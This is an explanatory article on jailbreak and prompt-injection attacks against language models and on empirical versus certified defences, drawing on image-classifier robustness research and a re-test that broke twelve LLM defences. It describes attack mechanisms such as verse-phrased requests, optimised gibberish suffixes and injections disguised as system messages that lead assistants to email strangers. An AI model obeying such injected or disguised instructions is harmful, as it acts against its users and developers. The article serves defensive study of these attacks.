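# Jailbreak attacks and defences for language models: repeated patching and the case for provable guarantees

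## What jailbreaks, defences and guarantees are

A large language model is a program that continues text, reading and writing it in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer public versions that hold a conversation. A model that can explain a chemistry lesson can often explain dangerous chemistry too, so developers try to make it decline certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers have introduced one defence after another, and researchers have repeatedly broken them. Some now argue that a defence should come with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed, because passing tests is not enough.

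### How a model comes to refuse

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a model has no settled habit of refusing. Developers add one through refusal training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the two stages that OpenAI uses. In the first, the model learns from worked examples. To create them, a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) is given a sensitive prompt and OpenAI's written safety policy, and produces a line of reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then sees the prompt without the policy and learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to apply the policy from memory. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring model grades them, and training makes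 answers like the well-graded ones more likely.

Plain refusal training grades a model on whether it refused when it should have, so the model's behaviour depends on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material at a distance. It fully answered the one in neutral engineering language and refused the slightly more suspicious one. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore graded the answer itself. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. Complete bomb-making instructions have *s* = 0 and so get no reward, however helpful they are. A refusal that points to a safe alternative can still get a substantial reward. In a controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses,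 while safety on openly malicious prompts stayed about the same.

Either way, training gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The model doesn't check requests against a list of forbidden ones, and it may respond differently to a request phrased unlike anything in its training examples.

### Safeguards around the model

A safeguard is any measure that blocks harmful use, including refusal training. Companies that run models on their own servers usually add others. The most common is a classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless and blocks the harmful text. An input classifier reads the user's message before the model replies, and an output classifier reads the reply before the user sees it. Companies can also use slower measures. Anthropic supplements its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline, and companies can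 monitor accounts for misuse and ban the people responsible.

Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards in sequence, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *AI Security Leaderboard*, based on tests they ran at the research organisation FAR.AI, and compare it to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. If three safeguards each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But jailbreaks, unlike engine failures, are deliberate. An attacker will look for a single phrasing that gets past every safeguard, and to the extent that one exists, the misses are not independent.

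A model loses much of this protection when its developer releases it for download. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, anyone who has a copy can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and disable the classifiers around it, and the developer can no longer patch that copy.

### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an attack in which a user gets a model to do something its developer doesn't want it to do. Suppose a school buys a chat model to tutor pupils in mathematics, and the developer wants it to give hints but never answers. If a pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer to question 7, and the model writes the play with the answer included, the pupil has jailbroken the model.

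A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with a one-off success in making a model say something offensive. The difference matters because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, so a trick that works once is not enough. Testers define "universal" differently, so their counts of universal jailbreaks are not directly comparable. Anthropic requires detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain, while Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains.

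The pupil's play is also a semantic jailbreak, which is written in ordinary, fluent language and works through its meaning. Other jailbreaks contain strings of characters that a search program has found by trial and error and that look like nothing a person would write. The idea behind a semantic jailbreak can be very simple. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes how researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into verse.

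Prompt injection, unlike jailbreaking, targets the model's user. Someone hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's interests. For example, a woman asks her assistant to summarise a pancake recipe from the web. The page's author has hidden a line telling AI systems to praise his brand of frying pan, so the summary praises it, and she may never notice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second* and note that real injections can aim to steal private data or delete files.

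### Measuring a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the safeguard fails. These two rates can differ greatly for the same defence. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others, the attack success rate is 1% when counted by attempts. But an attacker who can try each request 300 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, so the rate is about 95% when counted by requests.

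A safeguard can also have a low attack success rate without being useful. A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero, but its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, is 100%. As Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) write in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". They sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then disguised with known jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Those models may be robust, or they may refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for, or fail to understand the disguised request.

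Developers deliberately trade false positives against missed dangerous requests. In July 2026, Anthropic described a "safety margin" around the cybersecurity requests that the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 must catch. Requests inside the margin are mostly acceptable, but the classifiers block many of them because a wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false positives as a result. An attack success rate doesn't measure false positives, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies publish false-positive rates alongside it. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of 500 adversarial prompts, pairs each prompt with a benign version so that testers can measure both.

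### What a test can establish

An empirical defence is one whose support is that the attacks tried so far have failed. Static evaluation, which runs a fixed list of known attacks, gives the weakest support. Red teaming, in which authorised people or programs try to break the system to find its weaknesses, gives stronger support, and adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence, give the strongest. Even so, no number of failed attacks proves that a defence is robust, while a single successful one shows that it is not. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a good evaluation in their field can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

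In the FAR.AI tests, Timm and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 combinations of known tricks from a space of more than 100 million, and an expert assembled 500 more. None proved to be a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the random draws are a fair sample and the test recognises every success, zero in 1,000 supports the conclusion (at 95% confidence) that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work, which could still be 300,000 of them. But in a check against human judgement, the automated grader missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. The researchers had also left out every method that adjusts itself to the target's replies, because of the expense. They state that their result "does not guarantee security". In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported a universal jailbreak that drew help with cyberattacks from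 GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not contradict the FAR.AI result.

### The cycle of attack and repair

Most empirical defences live through some version of the same four steps.

1. A developer or research group publishes or deploys a defence, with a low attack success rate on the attacks known at the time.
2. An attacker studies it, by reading the paper or by sending the system many messages and noting what gets through.
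3. The attacker builds an attack on what they have learned, and it succeeds.
4. The defender fits a repair to that attack, for instance by adding it to the examples from which the model or its classifier learns. The repaired defence is then open to study again.

Moving second gives the attacker an advantage because the defender must decide how to handle every possible input before knowing which one will come. The attacker sees the defence first, can fail as often as time and money allow, and needs to succeed only once. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design of the system, since a defence that relies on secrecy works only until someone figures it out. Nasr and colleagues test language-model defences on the same assumption.

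Patches tend to be narrow. Timm and colleagues expect the exact wording of a widely shared jailbreak to work less well as companies patch it, but they expect the mechanism behind it to carry over to new wording. Of the 500 combinations that their expert assembled from such mechanisms, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the combinations were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.5's predecessor, Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

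Repairs can still make attacks harder. AISI tested two leading models released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for each. The first took an expert ten minutes with a publicly known technique, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new one. By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and Davies expects attacks to keep getting more elaborate as defences improve.

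### What a certificate must name

A certified defence comes with a proof, called a certificate, that no attack in a stated set succeeds, or that attacks succeed with at most a stated probability. The proof covers every input in the set, so it holds even if the attacker studies the defence before choosing an input. Cryptographers have long worked this way. Nasr and colleagues observe that cryptographers define security against all possible attackers within certain limits on computing power, including attackers whose methods nobody has invented.

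Written out, for an original prompt *x*, a certificate has the form

Pr[the response to *x′* has property *P*] ≥ 1 − *δ*, for every *x′* in *A*(*x*), under assumptions *H*.

*A*(*x*) is the attack set, the inputs that the certificate covers, such as all prompts that differ from *x* in at most five tokens. *P* is the guaranteed property, such as "the system refuses". *δ* is the probability of failure that the proof allows, and it is zero for a guarantee without exceptions. When *δ* is above zero, its meaning depends on what is random. If the defence makes new random choices for each message, an attacker who can send many messages gets many chances, as in the calculation with 300 attempts. *H* is the set of assumptions the proof makes about the attacker, the software or the model. If an assumption in *H* is false of the system in use, the guarantee may not hold even though the proof is correct.

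Some guarantees of this kind are easy to prove. Suppose the developer of the mathematics tutor adds a filter that blocks any reply containing a digit. Then no message, even from an adaptive attacker, can produce a reply with a digit in it. The attack set contains every possible message, *δ* is zero, and the only assumption is that every reply passes through a working filter. The guarantee is easy to prove because the property it covers is slightly different from the one the developer cares about. A pupil who asks for the answer in words still gets "forty-two", and if a pupil asks which page explains fractions, the filter blocks the reply because it includes a page number.

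The opposite compromise is to keep the property that matters and shrink the set of attacks until a proof becomes possible. For example, a guarantee that the system still refuses after any change of up to five tokens concerns the right property and rules out a very large number of attacks. But rewriting the whole request as a poem changes nearly every token, so the guarantee does not apply to that input.

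## Image classifiers: broken defences and the first certificates

Researchers first proved guarantees about small input changes for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ostrich" or "car". By then, other researchers had spent several years publishing defences for these classifiers that were then broken. Much of the pessimism about jailbreak defences comes from those failures, while the later proofs account for much of the hope for certified defences.

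### Adversarial examples

A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered images adversarial examples. For a photograph *x* and a wrong class *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network assign *x* + *r* to *l*. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) instead. The loss is low when the network gives class *l* a high probability, and the constant *c* sets how heavily large changes are penalised. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet classified a series of slightly altered photographs as ostriches.

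Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial changes are rare among possible small changes, so random testing will usually miss them, but a directed search finds them easily. Many of the resulting images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images.

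Security researchers found the same weakness in software that detects malicious PDF files. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the detector's gradient, which measures how much a small change in each feature of the input would raise or lower the detector's score. They altered a file step by step to lower its score and easily evaded the detectors.

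An adversarial example for an image *x* with correct label *y* is an image *x′* such that ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε* and the classifier gives *x′* a label other than *y*. The number *ε* limits the size of the change, which researchers mostly measure in two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images when each pixel value is treated as a coordinate.

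### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The attacker knew everything about the network and the defence except any random numbers the defence drew while running. They broke six defences completely and one partially. They left out two other defences that came with proofs.

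All seven broken defences blocked the usual attack on image classifiers without removing the adversarial examples. That attack computes the gradient of the classifier's error, shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats, so it fails if a defence makes the gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients, and they found three versions of it.

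Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so a tiny change in brightness usually changes nothing and occasionally flips a digit. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation. Other defences transform the image at random, for example by resizing and padding it, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. The inventors of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of draws, and the attack worked. A last group cleans the image through a long computation before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control when computed back through those steps. For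 one such defence, PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

Researchers learned that they should design attacks against their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented every one. Their attacks did not reduce every defence to zero accuracy, but most of the defences gave no more robustness than an undefended baseline model.

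This time the re-testers needed no new techniques. The original tests had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence, or had optimised the wrong quantity. One defence looked so well tested that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. It uses a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. The original attack used its small allowance of changes to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. The re-testers targeted one wrong class's detector at a time. In another paper, the attack code left out a standard step, and the defence itself ran the same code.

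The table gives the accuracy of some of these defences on attacked images. In every row, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the re-test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
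| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image first) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| ME-Net (masks and reconstructs the image) | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| One detector per class | 30% | 11% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A defence's empirical results therefore depend partly on the attacker's skill and patience. Carlini worked on both re-tests and on the 2025 re-test of language-model defences by Nasr and colleagues.

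### Training against the attack

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy of two of the nine ICLR defences, and both used adversarial training. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples paired with their correct labels. One of the two had modest claims to begin with, an accuracy of about 15% against fairly small changes. The other came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who defined the goal of training as

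min over *θ* of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖*v*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *v*, *y*) ].

Here *θ* stands for the network's weights, *v* for the attacker's change to the image, and *L* for the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

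To train a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues repeated the following steps.

1. Start from a random point close to a training image.
2. Compute the gradient and shift every pixel value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. Then move any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit.
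3. Do this seven times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, and go on to the next images with the changed network.

The attack in steps 1 to 3 is projected gradient descent. Because it runs against the current network each time, the network can't just learn to recognise a fixed set of attacks. Earlier versions of adversarial training used a single gradient step, which took less computation but could fail badly. A one-step attack produces a narrow range of examples, and when the changes to the images were large, the network learned to classify those examples but remained defenceless against attacks with more steps.

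Thermometer encoding with adversarial training shows the same problem. The training used an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the network ended up less robust than one with adversarial training alone, which scored about 50%.

Mądry and colleagues also gave evidence that their attack comes close to the worst case. When they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their network classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under their strongest attack, and Athalye and colleagues later measured 47%. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

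The result has lasted, but it is empirical. The inner maximum ranges over every permitted change, so if training could compute it exactly, a small loss would prove robustness. Projected gradient descent only approximates the maximum, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss may exist.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a method that does not search for the worst change. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used it to build the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but their proof guaranteed less robustness than the classifier had. Cohen and colleagues found exactly how much robustness the method guarantees.

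The method turns any classifier *f* into a new classifier *g*. Given an image *x*, the program makes many copies and adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel value in each copy. The developer chooses the noise's standard deviation, *σ*. The program then runs *f* on each copy, and *g* outputs the most common label. For this to work well, *f* must be good at classifying noisy images, so the developer trains it on them.

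Let *pA* be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same label to every image whose ℓ2 distance from *x* is less than

R = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose *σ* = 0.5 and *f* labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and 10% "cat". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size could alter one value by about 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each.

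The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. An attacker who adds a change *v* to the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from *x* to *x* + *v*. About *f* the proof uses only one fact, that it labels at least a share *pA* of the original cloud "dog". It then asks how small the share of "dog" votes in the shifted cloud could possibly be. Of all the classifiers consistent with that one fact, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to *v*, with "cat" on the side towards which the attacker is moving. For this classifier the share of "dog" votes after the shift is

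Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − ‖*v*‖/*σ*),

and every other classifier consistent with the fact does at least as well. The share stays above one half as long as ‖*v*‖ is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*pA*), which is the radius R for two labels. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves "dog" with at least 61% of the votes. At 0.64 the guaranteed share is down to 50%, and at 0.7 it is about 45%, so the proof no longer covers the image.

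The proof holds however the attacker chose *v*, because only the length of *v* appears in the formula. It also doesn't depend on how *f* works internally, because it already allows for the worst possible classifier. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be certified from *pA* and *pB* alone.

In practice nobody can compute *pA* exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that *pA* very probably exceeds. The chance of certifying too large a radius is then at most 0.1%. This is the certificate's *δ*. It comes from unlucky sampling during certification, so an attacker does not get this chance with each altered image. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because it needs only about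 100 copies. The program abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can therefore use a change slightly smaller than R to bring the vote near a tie and make the program abstain much of the time, even though the true majority is still correct.

### How much accuracy the proofs cover

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet, with a classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3.0, they reached 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which hides more of the image.

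Better components have since reduced this loss of accuracy. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) describes a version in which a diffusion model, a kind of network used to generate images, removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The proof still applies because *f* can be anything, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%. The classifier alone scores 88.6%, so the protection lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about six percentage points. At the largest radius tested, certified accuracy was 13.1%.

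More recent work has made certificates faster to compute and improved them on smaller images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that its method certifies almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses networks whose design limits how fast their output can change as the input changes, so they need no random noise. It reports the best results on nearly every measure for three collections of small images, except on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. There, a method from 2022 still leads, with 49.0% certified accuracy and 71.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

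Empirical defences have also improved. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and researchers can also submit adaptive attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements for some of the leaderboard's ImageNet models, with attacks allowed to change each pixel value by up to 4 levels. One of the stronger models, though not the leaderboard's best, classified 75.0% of unaltered images correctly and 53.6% under AutoAttack. It is harder to say how much ordinary accuracy such models lose because, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, comparing them with the best undefended classifiers mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in network design.

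That 53.6% is lower than the certified 71.1%, but it was measured against much larger attacks. An ImageNet classifier typically reads 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Changing all of these values by 4 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, twelve times the radius of 0.5. A smoothing certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover every such attack, and certified accuracy is already down to about 12% at a radius of 3.0. Adversarial training gives useful protection in tests against changes that are too large for smoothing to prove much about.

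### What images have that language lacks

These proofs concern the distance between images, and they are useful because nearby images usually show the same thing. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a tiny change to a picture doesn't normally change the object in it. All the images within a small radius of a photograph of a dog are, for practical purposes, photographs of the same dog, so a classifier should give them all the same label.

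Even for images, the certified radius is an imperfect match for what a person can see. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that makes changes larger than the certified radius but still invisible to a person. The classifier mislabels the altered image and issues a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate is correct, since nearby images do get the same label, but it doesn't show that someone has already moved the image far from the original.

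No measure of distance between texts works even this well. "How do I open my car without the key?" and "How do I open his car without the key?" differ by one word, but a developer might want a model to answer them differently. A poem can also make the same request in different words. Biggio and colleagues suggested limiting the number of words a spammer could change, reasoning that further changes would destroy the message. That makes sense for a spammer, who needs readers to receive the advertisement, but someone who wants dangerous information from a language model can word the question in any way that gets the answer. A program also can't add a little Gaussian noise to a word, so researchers who adapted smoothing to prompts used other random changes, such as replacing characters.

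Image classifiers also have a clear right answer, because each test photograph comes with a label that a program can check the output against. The list of possible labels is fixed, so votes are easy to count. Two good replies from a language model rarely use the same words, so someone must sort the replies into classes such as "refused" and "complied" before counting votes. Sorting them takes judgement, and automated graders such as the one in the FAR.AI tests make mistakes. Developers must also decide which requests the model should refuse, and no test set can settle that for questions like the one about igniting fireworks at a distance.

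## Twelve language-model defences tested again by adaptive attackers

Until the middle of 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks for language models by hand. The attacks that break image classifiers worked poorly on text, because a program can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with another one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The strings mostly look like gibberish, but they made Vicuna, a small open model, comply with 99 of 100 harmful test requests.

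The search ran only on small open models, but the strings also worked on commercial ones. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues wondered whether an "arms race" like the one over image classifiers would follow. They noted that developers almost never used the best image defences, including adversarial training and randomized smoothing, because these had drawbacks and protected against only a narrow range of attacks. Kolter, one of the group, had co-written the 2019 proof for randomized smoothing.

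### Defences against gibberish

Within two months, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) had tested several simple defences against the new attack. Most relied on some regularity in the attack strings.

A perplexity filter relies on their strangeness. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of *n* tokens, its logarithm is

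−(1/*n*) × the sum over *i* of log *p*(*xᵢ* | the tokens before *xᵢ*),

and the filter blocks the prompt if this average exceeds a threshold. A token that the model expected with probability 1/10 adds about 2.3 to the sum, while one it expected with probability 1/100,000 adds about 11.5. Forty ordinary tokens followed by ten very strange ones therefore average only about 4.1, so a long request can hide a short string. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues also tested a version that checks the prompt in stretches of ten tokens. Both versions caught practically every string, but the stricter one also blocked about 9% of ordinary prompts.

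Paraphrasing relies on the attack strings being fragile. A second model rewrites each prompt before the main model sees it, which usually removes the gibberish. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without an attack string. It barely fell on Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a string. Rewriting also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by roughly 10 to 15%.

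Retokenization splits tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" reaches the model as "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but the model no longer receives the exact combination of tokens that the attacker's search found. On Vicuna, this reduced the attack's success rate only to 52%. The model also answered harmful requests with no attack added more often, apparently because its refusals also depended on the usual tokens.

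Adversarial training did worst. Mądry and colleagues had generated new attacks at every training step for images, but finding one adversarial string for a language model could take hours. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on harmful prompts written by people, and the attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

Developers also added defensive instructions to the prompt. These rely on the model giving the developer's instructions more weight than the attacker's, and attackers soon learned to write counter-instructions.

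Jain and colleagues then attacked their own defences and showed that an attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can make it reproduce the string intact. The perplexity filter held up better. Even when they made the search favour fluent strings as strongly as possible without making it useless, only about 20% of the strings passed the stricter filter. They attributed this to the weakness of search programs for text, since a single run already took about half a million model evaluations. They wrote that a much better program would put language models in roughly the same position as image classifiers.

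Weak attacks also made defences hard to judge. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers could check an attack on an image classifier by letting it change the image without limit. The attack should then always succeed, so a failure means something is wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often failed even with no limit and no added defence, so a low attack success rate might show only that the attack was weak.

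### How the re-test worked

Nasr and colleagues released a re-test of twelve defences in October 2025, and the security conference USENIX Security published it in 2026. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One member, Sitawarin, had co-invented StruQ, a defence that the re-test broke. The twelve defences fall into four groups.

- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add text to the prompt or mark parts of it.
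- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign) change the model's weights.
- Filtering defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) put a separate classifier around the model.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

Nasr and colleagues used four methods to search for attacks, choosing whichever seemed most likely to work against each defence. The first was the gradient search of 2023, which they used only on RPO and still consider unreliable. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

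In 2023, attackers lacked a strong search program for text, and language models have since filled much of that gap. They write attacks in ordinary sentences, which are hard for a perplexity filter to detect.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant performs tasks for a user with tools such as email and a calendar. An injection succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's instruction, for instance by emailing a stranger. The automated search made up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

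### Prompting and training defences

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, so the model reads it last. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% for this kind of defence with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but their search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

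Prompting contributed little even to the 1% attack success rate, which came from combining Spotlighting with a model that Meta-SecAlign had already hardened. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time against that model alone. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, it succeeded in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data. It gives such data its own message type and builds training examples as follows.

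1. Take a request with its data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data, usually at the beginning or the end.
3. Have the original model answer the request without the insertion. This is the good reply, *y*⁺.
4. Have it answer the inserted instruction alone. This is the bad reply, *y*⁻.

Training then minimises

−log S( *β* [ log( *π*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *π₀*(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *π₀*(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] ).

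Here *x* is the request with the altered data, *π* gives the probability of a reply under the model in training, and *π₀* gives it under the original model. The logistic function *S* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the difference affects training. The loss falls as the model in training makes the good reply more likely, and the bad one less likely, than the original model did.

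Chen and colleagues reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%. Most of the attacks that broke the training defences were disguised as system messages. Training on simple insertions had not prepared the models for these. The training did make working injections somewhat harder to find. The search typically needed 37 attempts, compared with 14 against the same model without the defence.

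Circuit Breakers, which Zou, Kolter and others published in 2024, defends against jailbreaks by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. One part of the training loss penalises similarity between the new model's activations on harmful text and the original model's. Another part keeps the activations on harmless text close to what they were. A model that starts to write something harmful should then break off or produce nonsense. In principle this covers new jailbreaks too, because the training targets the harmful content rather than the wording of the request. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with reinforcement learning on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and succeeded 100% of the time. The same method succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which runs an automated search for protective text to add to the prompt.

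### Filters and hidden checks

PIGuard is a small language model trained to tell harmless text from known attacks. It resisted attacks better than the other filters, but Nasr and colleagues still got past it in 71% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also blocked a lot of harmless data, and the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell from 74% to 39%.

MELON runs the assistant twice. In the first run, the assistant does what the user asked, and MELON records every action it takes with its tools. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the data from the first run. If the assistant repeats an action from the first run, the instruction for it probably came from the data rather than the user, so MELON reports an injection.

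This reasoning assumes that an injection acts the same way in both runs. The search found injections that took effect only in the first run. It succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B with no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues supplied that information. The title of the paper that introduced MELON calls it a "provable defense", but a proof that assumes the two runs match does not cover an injection that behaves differently in each.

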